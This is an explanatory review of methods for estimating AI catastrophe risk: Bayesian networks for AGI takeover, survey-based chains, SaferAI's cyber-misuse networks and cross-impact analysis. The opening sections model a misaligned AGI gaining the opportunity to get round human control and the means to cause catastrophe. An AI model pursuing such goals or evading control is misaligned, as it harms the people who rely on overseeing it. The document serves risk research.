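The next layer is based on how courts assess guilt. To cause a catastrophe, an AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (it can get round human control) and the means (enough power). If a workable design exists, motive and opportunity each have an 80% probability when the users don't understand the system and a 60% probability when they do. Two more events cover whether people want the AGI and whether they build it. The last event is the catastrophe, which can happen only if the AGI has been built and has all three. Its probability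 is then 95% if people want the AGI and 10% if they don't.

Pilditch drew 10,000 sets of values for each year to allow for uncertainty in the probability tables. The estimated probability of catastrophe was 1.7% (±1.25 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If somebody has built an AGI, the estimates are 5.3% by 2070 and 11.2% by 2100.

With the central values alone, the network gives 1.6% for 2070. Multiplying the marginal probabilities as if the events were independent would give about 0.5%. The network's figure is about three times as high, mainly because motive, means, opportunity and the building of an AGI all depend on the same design.

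The answer is lower than Carlsmith's 5% because of the probabilities used, not the model's structure. Much of the difference comes from the 20% chance that the surrounding system gives the AGI the means to cause a catastrophe. Raising this one figure to 65% raises the total to 5.1%. Pilditch, who isn't an AI specialist, recommends more research on this probability and describes many of the conditional probabilities as placeholders.

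The network can also show which assumptions a policy conclusion depends on. The risk by 2070 is 2.9% if users can never recognise an AGI's dangerous features and 0.2% if they always can. This difference seems to strongly support research that makes AI systems easier to inspect, but it depends heavily on one row of a table, which gives people only a 1% chance of wanting an AGI that they know to be misaligned and uncontrollable. Developers in a race might want it anyway, perhaps because each doubts the warning signs or expects a rival to go ahead. If that 1% were 50%, perfect inspection would reduce the risk only to 1.9%.

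The model runs separately for each year, so an accident in 2040 can't make people more careful in 2041. Pilditch suggests a dynamic Bayesian network as the next step.

### Extracting networks from texts

Building such models by hand takes weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes software that uses language models to build them in minutes. The software first turns a text into a hierarchy of claims, with each claim's supporting claims beneath it. It then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Users can compare networks built from different writers' texts or test a policy in each.

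The thesis reports successful extractions of several complex arguments, including Carlsmith's. Two people also extracted networks by hand from Carlsmith's report and one other paper. The independent extractions matched in structure but differed in their probabilities. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

The structure is easier to recover, probably because writers usually explain which claims support which but rarely give a probability for every combination of circumstances. Carlsmith gave six numbers, and a network with more branches than his chain needs conditional probabilities that he never stated. If a language model supplies them, the network no longer represents only Carlsmith's opinion. Even a perfect extraction would only reproduce what he believes, which helps to find where two writers disagree but doesn't show which of them is right.

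### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Critics of chains like Carlsmith's say that a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Defenders reply that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct.

The defenders are right about the arithmetic, because splitting a step doesn't change the result if the estimates are consistent. In Pilditch's example the result does change, but only because the new estimates contradict the old one. The example starts with a 30% chance that building an AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that somebody builds one if it is, which makes 24%. Pilditch then adds the question of whether people have an incentive to build it, and the result falls to 17%. The new estimates are a 60% chance of an incentive, a 90% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI if there is an incentive, and a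 5% chance if there isn't. Together they give a 56% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI, not 80%. Either the first estimate was too high or the new ones are too low, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

The critics' better argument is that people may set the probabilities of individual steps too low. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, readers have to imagine that companies have already deployed dangerous systems and that those systems have done great damage. Someone who thought this unlikely should conclude that, in that world, safeguards are weaker than they had believed, and should raise their probabilities for the later steps. Many people probably don't raise them enough and give something closer to the figure they would give today. They may also avoid extreme numbers. A person who never goes above 90% can't get a total above about 53% from six steps, however convinced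 they are.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* accepts that this becomes more likely as a chain gets longer, and proposes a version with three steps: when AGI arrives, how hard it is to align (to give the goals its makers intend), and how likely a takeover is if it is misaligned. The workshop participants found a related problem in Carlsmith's third premise. Even if safe systems are much harder to build, careful developers may still have built some, and these might help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone who estimates the fourth premise therefore has to average over futures with and without such defenders, and with and without early accidents that alarmed governments. A single conditional probability can be correct here, but it doesn't show these separate cases as a network would.

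Bates provides some evidence on how large the effect is. He surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents AGI, and also estimated the whole risk directly. One step differed from Carlsmith's because the survey counted only catastrophes that nobody had deliberately told an AI to cause.

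| | Six average answers multiplied | Average direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Self-described experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

Answers were about a fifth to a quarter lower when the question was split into steps, a much smaller effect than the claim that "almost anything can look unlikely" suggests. But respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other, so asking separate groups would be a better test. The gap could also come from multiplying average answers, which gives too low a result when the same people are pessimistic about every step.

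### Does uncertainty make a low risk likelier?

Bates wrote his essay for the same contest. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table, although both figures come from the same survey answers.

Bates borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, then another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at or above 50%. Low results are common because a single very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

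The 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results, not the probability of a catastrophe. A geometric mean gives very low values a lot of influence. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the geometric mean is 1.7%, but your probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 15%.

The Analytica model shows the same thing with Carlsmith's numbers. As its builders add more uncertainty to each premise, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. They conclude that the fall in risk is an illusion.

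The original use of the method doesn't have this problem. The calculation about aliens estimates the number of civilisations, which is then used to find the probability that there are none. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone. More uncertainty can therefore make an empty galaxy more likely. Carlsmith's chain already gives a probability, so the only step left is to average it.

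The direction of the effect also depends on whether the modeller lists steps that must all happen for a disaster or steps that must all go right for survival. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If the two probabilities vary independently, the risk is 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%, so the median is 9% and the average 25%. If survival instead requires two things to go right, with the same numbers, the median risk is 91% and the average 75%. In both versions, treating each step as 50% gives the correct average. Adding uncertainty changes only the median, lowering it in the first version and raising it in the second.

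Bates warns against relying on a single summary figure, and his practical advice doesn't depend on this one. If most of the risk lies in a few possible worlds, it is worth finding out whether we live in one of them. In the first version of the example, suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000 units and a safety programme costs 60 and halves the risk. Without more information, buying the programme gains 65 units on average. If research could first reveal the true risk, society would buy the programme only when the risk was 81%, and would gain 86 units on average. The research is therefore worth up to 21 units. Bates would direct it at whether people could contain a misaligned AI, the step on which experts and other respondents disagreed most.

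### When the estimates move together

Bates drew each answer separately, assuming that a person's answers to different questions are independent. He calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The Analytica model makes the same assumption, although its builders say the true correlations are probably not zero.

The example with two steps shows how much can depend on this.

| How the two probabilities vary | Possible risks | Average | Geometric mean |
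|---|---|---|---|
| One is high when the other is low | always 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Independently | 81%, 9%, 9% or 1% | 25% | 9% |
| Together | 81% or 1% | 41% | 9% |

With six such steps, the average is 1 in 64 if they vary independently and more than 1 in 4 if they move together. The geometric mean is the same in every row, so Bates's 1.6% would not have changed if he had kept each respondent's answers together, but the ordinary average and the share of low results could have. In the table, the third row has a higher average risk than the second, but also a higher chance that the risk is only 1% (a half rather than a quarter). So Bates could be right that we probably live in a low-risk world, even if the overall probability of catastrophe is higher than his simulations imply.

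In models of AI takeover, the probabilities of the premises are more likely to rise and fall together than to move in opposite directions. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to deploy misaligned systems, and people are less likely to correct them in time. The reviewers' estimates in the Analytica model also suggest this. Their median was 9.15%, but it fell below 1% when the software drew each premise's probability separately from a distribution fitted to their answers. Separate draws produce simulated reviewers who give five premises a high probability and the sixth a low one, and there may be few real people like that. Some correlations could be negative. Bates suggests that if the first AGI is a copy of a human brain, AGI might be both easier to build and easier to align.

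A modeller can deal with this by calculating the chain separately for each respondent, as with the experts' estimates in the previous section, or by adding the shared cause to the network. In the third row of the table, the shared cause could be "alignment is hard", with a 50% chance and an arrow to each step. Each step then has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it isn't. The chance that both steps happen is 41%, and the chance of the second given the first is 82%.

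A chain with 50% for the first step and 82% for the second gives the same 41%, as defenders of chains would expect. But entering 50% for both steps gives 25%.

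## What have models of AI misuse found?

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, but criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. Researchers who model misuse can therefore start from records of real attacks and estimate how much AI adds. At the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine Bayesian networks, one for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. (Some papers cite this report as "Barrett et al.", after Steve Barrett, who is not the Barrett of Barrett and Baum.)

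Each network estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars when attackers have no useful AI (the baseline), when they have the best AI of October 2025, and when they have AI that can reliably solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

### Nine scenarios and four factors

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by deceptive email |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; theft and sale of login details |
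| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Knocking services offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading cyber institutions, such as state hacking units | Sabotage of a small electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| A top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

In every scenario, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each factor by a fifth, the expected loss more than doubles, to $207 million.

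Multiplying averages like this requires the factors to be independent, and they may not be. Suppose AI doubles the number of groups, but the new groups succeed only 0.5% of the time. Successful attacks then rise from 200 to 250, not to 400. Similarly, the experts who worked on one of the networks said that AI might help the weaker gangs most, but that those gangs also carry out fewer attacks. To get the right total, an expert has to lower the average chance of success when raising the number of attackers.

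The chance that an attack succeeds depends on a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 broad aims, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. They decided against a detailed attack tree for one typical computer network because it would have needed too many estimates and there is little data on any particular network.

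Some steps allow several methods, which the model can combine in three ways. If one method works 50% of the time and another 30%, the step succeeds 15% of the time when the attacker needs both, and 65% when either is enough and the attacker can try both. When the attacker can try only one, the chance is between 30% and 50%, depending on how likely the attacker is to choose each method. The first two figures assume that the methods succeed or fail independently of each other.

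### How dependence enters the networks

Each network has an AI system's scores on two benchmarks at the top. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each factor that AI might affect has one of these scores as a parent, so a more capable system can raise several factors at once.

This arrangement represents less dependence than it seems to. In the main results, Murray and colleagues fix both benchmark scores, and once a common cause is known, it no longer makes its effects dependent on each other. The scores therefore explain why all the steps get easier from one setting to the next, but they add no dependence between steps within a setting. A user can enter uncertain scores instead, but neither benchmark has a parent, so the network would treat a system's results on two hacking tests as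 unrelated.

The steps are also linked directly. Instead of making each step conditional on all the earlier ones, Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition it only on the one before, which is easier to think about:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps, and B is the benchmark score. To test the shortcut, suppose that each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time against the half of targets with poor defences, and 10% of the time against the half with good defences. Suppose also that a step can succeed even if an earlier one fails.

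| How the six steps are combined | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each conditional on all earlier steps (correct) | 26.6% |
| Each conditional on the previous step only | 18.5% |
| Treated as independent | 1.6% |

The shortcut captures most of the dependence but gives too low an answer, because one success is weaker evidence of poor defences than five are. It becomes exact if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones, because success at the previous step then implies success at every step before it.

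Murray and colleagues justify the shortcut differently, by pointing out that the attack fails if any step fails. But that is also true in the example, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The formula's order can also differ from the attack's, and one step may stand for something the attacker does several times, so it isn't always clear what "reaching" a step means. The experts may have answered the right question anyway, since some put the last technical step close to 100% because an attacker who had completed everything before it would know the victim's systems well.

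Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't answer every kind of question. Experts estimated how likely each step is if the previous one succeeds, but not if it fails, so half of each probability table is missing. The other half is enough to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds. But a company that finds evidence of one step can't use the network to work out how likely the others are, and this kind of inference is one of the main reasons to use a Bayesian network.

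The last source of dependence is the experts themselves. Each run of the random (Monte Carlo) sampling picks one expert at random and uses that expert's estimates for every factor, which keeps each expert's numbers together. It then draws a value for each factor from a probability distribution fitted to the expert's best guess and range, and multiplies the values. Because these draws are independent, the method leaves out any correlation between an expert's uncertainties about different factors. For example, an expert might think that if AI turns out to help with one step, it will probably help with the next.

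### Nine people and five personas

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The scenario has ten factors, and for each factor the experts considered five levels of AI ability, represented by benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. This required 50 sets of estimates with written reasons in each of the IDEA protocol's two rounds.

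The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks. Some of their arguments concerned things no hacking benchmark measures. For example, technical skill may not be the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang, since one well-known gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. More attacks also attract more police attention, and a company's decision to pay a ransom may depend more on its own policy than on how well the criminals negotiate.

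A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Ideally, experts whose answers are far from the group's average would give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range averaged 0.38, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

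For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values. Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine people. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower.

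The agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but the expected loss depends just as much on the quantities. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as large, the expected loss is an eighth as large. In the ransomware scenario, people's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The true increase is unknown, so this doesn't show which estimate is right. The human average also depends heavily on a few extreme results, and is higher than at least three-quarters of the values in the simulation.

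The simulated experts also made a logical mistake by giving lower estimates for harder tasks on some factors. Their instructions stated that the imagined AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, so a harder task should never mean less help for attackers. Human estimates of total risk always rose with difficulty, but the people had seen all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to put their answers in order.

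### More risk in seven scenarios, less in two

The expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and it rose further with AI that solves all the benchmark tasks. This further increase is unsurprising, since the estimators knew that the imagined AI was more capable. The size of the increase is more informative, but it depends on the estimates for quantities, where people and simulated experts disagreed most.

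The largest increase in the October 2025 setting was in email fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought that AI already helps with writing personal messages and researching victims. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests deception, so the network relies on the assumption that a system's skill at hacking puzzles also indicates how well it can deceive people. One argument in the human discussion was that this link is weakening, because recent training methods can make a system much better at technical work without improving its writing much.

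Murray and colleagues also calculated how much of the change came from each factor, using logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the chance of success by half, the loss triples, and the attackers account for 63% of the change (log 2 ÷ log 3). No factor contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. If the estimates are right, a policy that only makes attacks less likely to succeed would leave much of the increase unaddressed.

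The scenarios with small and large targets tested whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of this. For sabotage, AI increased the number of attackers more for large electricity companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected loss was lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which alone can lower an average.

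To see why, take the formula that the model uses for quantities, in which the average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, divided by six. With invented numbers:

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 10 | 195 | 40 |
| With AI | 5 | 15 | 31 | 16 |

The estimator thinks that AI raises the most likely value by half, but the average falls by 60% because the range estimated with AI leaves out the high values, which the estimator may have had no reason to rule out. Modellers could avoid this by asking how many times larger AI makes each quantity and multiplying the whole baseline range by the answer. The same narrowing lowered some factors in other scenarios, though increases in other factors outweighed it, so the models may understate AI's effect there too.

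Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend them only for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Even these comparisons need care, because the narrowing affected some scenarios more than others. The models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get past all of an AI system's safeguards. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the chance that attackers gain access. That chance should apply only to the loss that AI adds. If the loss is $100 million without AI and $250 million with it, and half of attackers get access, the expected loss is $175 million, not $125 million.

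### How old is the "state of the art"?

A network needs a single level of ability for each benchmark, but real systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they could find results for had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three harder ones.

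The human experts considered only five of the tasks, so their version of the model uses the hardest of those five that the system should be able to solve. Murray and colleagues give this task's rank as 13 in their text but 16 in their table. If 16 is right, the task is too hard for the system under their rule, and the human estimates of AI's effect in October 2025 are too high.

Other choices push the estimate down. The BountyBench results did not include newer systems, even at the time. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer tried later that year. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so both the seven-scenario and the two-scenario results now describe an earlier generation of AI.

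The espionage result looked doubtful within weeks. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 investigation in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. One campaign isn't enough to estimate the yearly loss, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly hinders such attackers.

Users can update the networks by entering new benchmark scores, without questioning the experts again. But once a system solves every task in both benchmarks, the network produces the same result for it as for any better system. The experts also based their estimates on the defences of 2025.

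### Can the method cover biological misuse?

In their separate methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they designed the approach to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. They tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where there is far more data. They don't claim it works for gradual harms such as labour market disruption.

For biological misuse, estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead are conditional forecasts rather than networks. Righetti and Halstead start from a hypothetical experimental result, such as AI adding 10 percentage points to the share of science students who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much the chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic would rise.

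A network could make the steps in between explicit, including how many people would try and what else they would need. The starting level also matters. If everything else stays the same, an increase from 5% to 15% triples the risk, while an increase from 50% to 60% raises it by only a fifth. People with the skill to make a virus may not be the ones who want to cause an epidemic, so a modeller would also need to estimate how much the two groups overlap.

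### Thresholds that a network could calculate

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of modelling. Jackson and colleagues describe the requirements in their paper on the expert workshop. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. California's law SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. Neither the Code nor the law specifies how to calculate the probability of such an event.

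AI companies already have thresholds, but most describe what a system can do. Jackson and colleagues' January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds criticises these for using vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for treating a system as either dangerous or safe. Companies also tend to compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI, so each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing. A few thresholds contain numbers. The developer Magic set one at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at a doubling of attackers' productivity, but later removed it.

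Jackson and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, propose calculating thresholds with a Bayesian network. The network would include AI abilities, attackers' behaviour and defences, and would end in a node for the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Users could ask which unexpected improvement in an AI ability would do most to push the risk over the threshold, or which defence would lower the risk most.

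Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or when it causes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They concede that this wording shares some of the faults they criticise. The wording is also too vague to define an event, since two people could look back at the same year and disagree about whether the shift was dramatic. Breaking the threshold into measurable parts helps only if someone also specifies which combination of those parts meets it.

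The worked example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to reveal information or open a harmful link. The network's final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its causes include how well AI writes and how well technical filters work.

Jackson and colleagues collect evidence that could help fill in the tables. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on automated AI phishing messages, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that a language model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If both figures held in practice, recipients without the filter would click on 54% of the AI messages sent to them, while recipients with it would click on only 1.5%, because the filter would block most of the messages. If half of all recipients had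 the filter, the average would be about 28%. The click rate therefore depends heavily on how many organisations use such filters and on whether attackers learn to evade them.

An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused, because other things also changed in those five years.

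Jackson and colleagues' diagrams are illustrations, and they do not calculate the probability that AI has crossed the sample threshold. SaferAI's networks do include numbers. Researchers from both groups co-wrote the workshop paper, which compares the two approaches and treats their strengths as complementary.

However, these estimates would need further work before they could be compared with a threshold like California's. SaferAI's networks estimate the average loss per year, and the ranges around the results show how unsure the experts are about that average. An average of $100 million could mean a loss of $100 million every year, or a loss of $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The chance of losing more than $1 billion in a given year is zero in the first case and 1% in the second. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer such a probability, and that extreme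 losses probably need a separate model.

Somebody must also decide how high a probability of harm is too high, because a Bayesian network can't determine this. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules described here set no comparable limit for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

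## How does cross-impact analysis work?

Cross-impact analysis, which is about twenty years older than Bayesian networks, is a way of assessing how one event would change the prospects of another, taking events two at a time. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) sort its many versions into three families. The first simulates events and counts how often each occurs, the second calculates a probability for every combination of events, and the third looks for mutually consistent combinations without using probabilities.

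### From a card game to a computer program

The first version was a game called *Future*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the aluminium company Kaiser. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. They could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes the best investment was in an earlier event that made it more likely.

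Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the idea into a computer program in 1968. The analyst supplies an initial probability for each event and a matrix of impacts, whose rows are the events that happen and whose columns are the events they affect. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. If it does, the program adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It then picks another event, and continues until it has decided them all. If one event has to come before another, the program decides the earlier one first. Gordon and Hayward repeated this 1,000 times and took the share of runs in which an event happened as its new probability.

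Their adjustment formula, slightly rearranged, is:

P′ = P + k × S × (t − tₘ)/t × P × (1 − P)

P is the event's probability before the impact and P′ is its probability afterwards. k is 1 if the impact makes the event more likely and −1 if less likely, and S is the strength of the impact, from 0 to 1. The forecast covers t years, and the first event happens in year tₘ, so an early event has more effect than a late one. The strongest possible positive impact, at the start of the forecast, raises a probability from 50% to 75%.

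Gordon and Hayward chose this curve for convenience and suggested that people try others. It keeps every probability between 0% and 100%, but it can at most double a small one. In the four-event network, news of a theft raises the probability of an incident from 3.59% to 14.7%, while the strongest impact the formula allows would raise it only to 7.05%. Selwyn Enzer, who developed the method further, pointed out this limit. The limit matters a great deal for catastrophes because their initial probabilities are small.

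The 1968 program also did not adjust the other probabilities when an event didn't happen. Suppose it first decides whether the theft happens. If there is a theft, an incident has a 14.7% chance. If there isn't, the program leaves the chance at 3.59%, but it should lower it to 1.1%. On average, an incident then has a 5.6% chance, although the analyst started from 3.59% and has learned nothing new.

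This may or may not be a mistake, depending on which of two meanings described by Gordon the initial probability has. Experts may judge each event as if none of the others had happened, in which case the program is right to make no adjustment when they don't happen. Or they may already allow for the other events, as the 3.59% does, in which case the program counts the danger from thefts twice. With the second meaning, the simulated probabilities should be close to the initial ones, and the simulation is useful mainly for testing changes, such as a policy that lowers the probability of one event or weakens its effect on another.

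Later programs adjust odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and also make an adjustment when an event fails to happen. In Gordon's illustration, one event raises the probability of another from 25% to 60%. The second event's odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever the first event happens. This removes the limit on small probabilities, but it can exaggerate the combined effect of several events. In the four-event network, theft multiplies the odds of an incident by 4.6 and cut testing multiplies them by 3.1. A program that applies both multipliers gives an incident a 35% chance when both events have happened, compared with 20% in the network's table. Theft and cut testing tend to occur together, so each multiplier already includes part of the other's effect.

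### Numbers that contradict one another

Experts fill in each cell of the matrix separately, so their answers may not fit any joint distribution. In the four-event network, the probability is 31% for cut testing and 18.5% for theft. Developers cut their testing in 67% of the futures with a theft, so both events happen in 12.4% of all futures, or 40% of the futures with cut testing. An expert who gives the first three probabilities contradicts herself if she then says that theft has a 60% chance when testing is cut.

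Gordon gives the limits that the two marginal probabilities place on a conditional probability:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) ÷ P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(B)

For example, if A happens in 50 of 100 possible futures and B in 60, both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50, so the probability of A given B must be between 17% and 83%. The upper limit for the probability of theft given cut testing is 59.7%, so this check narrowly rejects the answer of 60%. It would accept an answer of 50%, even though 50% also contradicts the 67%.

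Gordon's own illustration has this fault. His matrix for four imaginary events contains 12 conditional probabilities, all within the limits, but they conflict for all six pairs of events. For example, events 1 and 2 have initial probabilities of 25% and 40%. The matrix gives event 2 a 50% chance if event 1 happens, so both would happen in 12.5% of futures. But it also gives event 1 a 60% chance if event 2 happens, so both would happen in 24% of futures.

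People can easily give such answers because "if this event happens" can mean observing the event or causing it. An expert who imagines causing an incident may reasonably leave the probability of theft at 18.5%, but the matrix should contain the probability after observing an incident, which is 76%.

Gordon considers these contradictions useful because experts learn about the events by resolving them. This is more plausible for a small matrix than for a large one. A matrix for *n* events has *n*² − *n* cells to fill in, and Gordon writes that most studies include between 10 and 40 events, or 90 to 1,560 cells. Correcting one cell can create a new conflict with others, and someone then has to decide which earlier answer was wrong.

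### Scores instead of probabilities

Cross-impact balances, a version Weimer-Jehle invented in 2001, avoid this problem by not using probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that knowledge about political and social systems is often qualitative, and that critics had objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgement. In this method, experts choose a set of factors, each with two or more possible states. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.

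A scenario consists of one state for every factor. To test a scenario, the analyst takes each factor in turn and, for each of its possible states, adds up the scores from the states chosen for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if every factor's chosen state has the highest total or ties for it.

Here is an example with three factors and invented scores. The race between AI developers can be intense or mild, government oversight strict or lax, and serious incidents frequent or rare.

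| If this is the case | Score for intense race | Score for strict oversight | Score for frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | | −2 | +2 |
| Mild race | | +1 | −1 |
| Strict oversight | −2 | | −2 |
| Lax oversight | +1 | | +1 |
| Frequent incidents | −1 | +3 | |
| Rare incidents | 0 | 0 | |

The other state of each factor (mild, lax or rare) gets the opposite score. In a scenario with an intense race, lax oversight and rare incidents, the intense race gets +1 from lax oversight and nothing from rare incidents, so it scores higher than a mild race, which gets −1. Lax oversight gets +2 from the intense race, so it is consistent too. But frequent incidents get +3 (+2 from the race and +1 from lax oversight) while rare incidents get −3, so the scenario is inconsistent.

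The same test gives these results for all eight scenarios:

| Race | Oversight | Incidents | Factors that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | strict | rare | none |
| mild | strict | frequent | incidents |
| mild | lax | rare | race, oversight |
| mild | lax | frequent | oversight |
| intense | strict | rare | race, oversight |
| intense | strict | frequent | race |
| intense | lax | rare | incidents |
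| intense | lax | frequent | oversight |

Only the first scenario is consistent, and it is also the safest. A report that listed the consistent scenarios would describe only a mild race, strict oversight and rare incidents.

Analysts can test every scenario, as here, or search for consistent ones by repeated updating. In the usual form of the search, they start from any scenario and move every factor that doesn't fit to its highest-scoring state, all at the same time. They repeat this until nothing changes. Weimer-Jehle leaves open what to do when two states tie, so suppose that a tied factor stays as it is. Starting from an intense race, lax oversight and rare incidents, the search goes as follows:

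1. Incidents become frequent.
2. Oversight becomes strict.
3. The race becomes mild.
4. Incidents become rare again.

The search passes through three scenarios with frequent incidents before it ends at the consistent scenario. The steps don't represent years, and Weimer-Jehle introduces updating as a way to find consistent scenarios rather than as a forecast. Still, the sequence is a plausible history in which developers race under lax rules, incidents pile up, the government cracks down and the race eases. Someone assessing the risk would care most about the period of frequent incidents, which the list of consistent scenarios leaves out.

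Updating doesn't always reach a consistent scenario. If the search starts from an intense race, strict oversight and rare incidents, the race becomes mild and oversight becomes lax in the same step. Both then change back, and the cycle repeats forever. The cycle disappears if the analyst changes one factor at a time, beginning with the race. Weimer-Jehle notes that the choice of updating rule doesn't affect which scenarios are consistent, but may affect which cycles appear.

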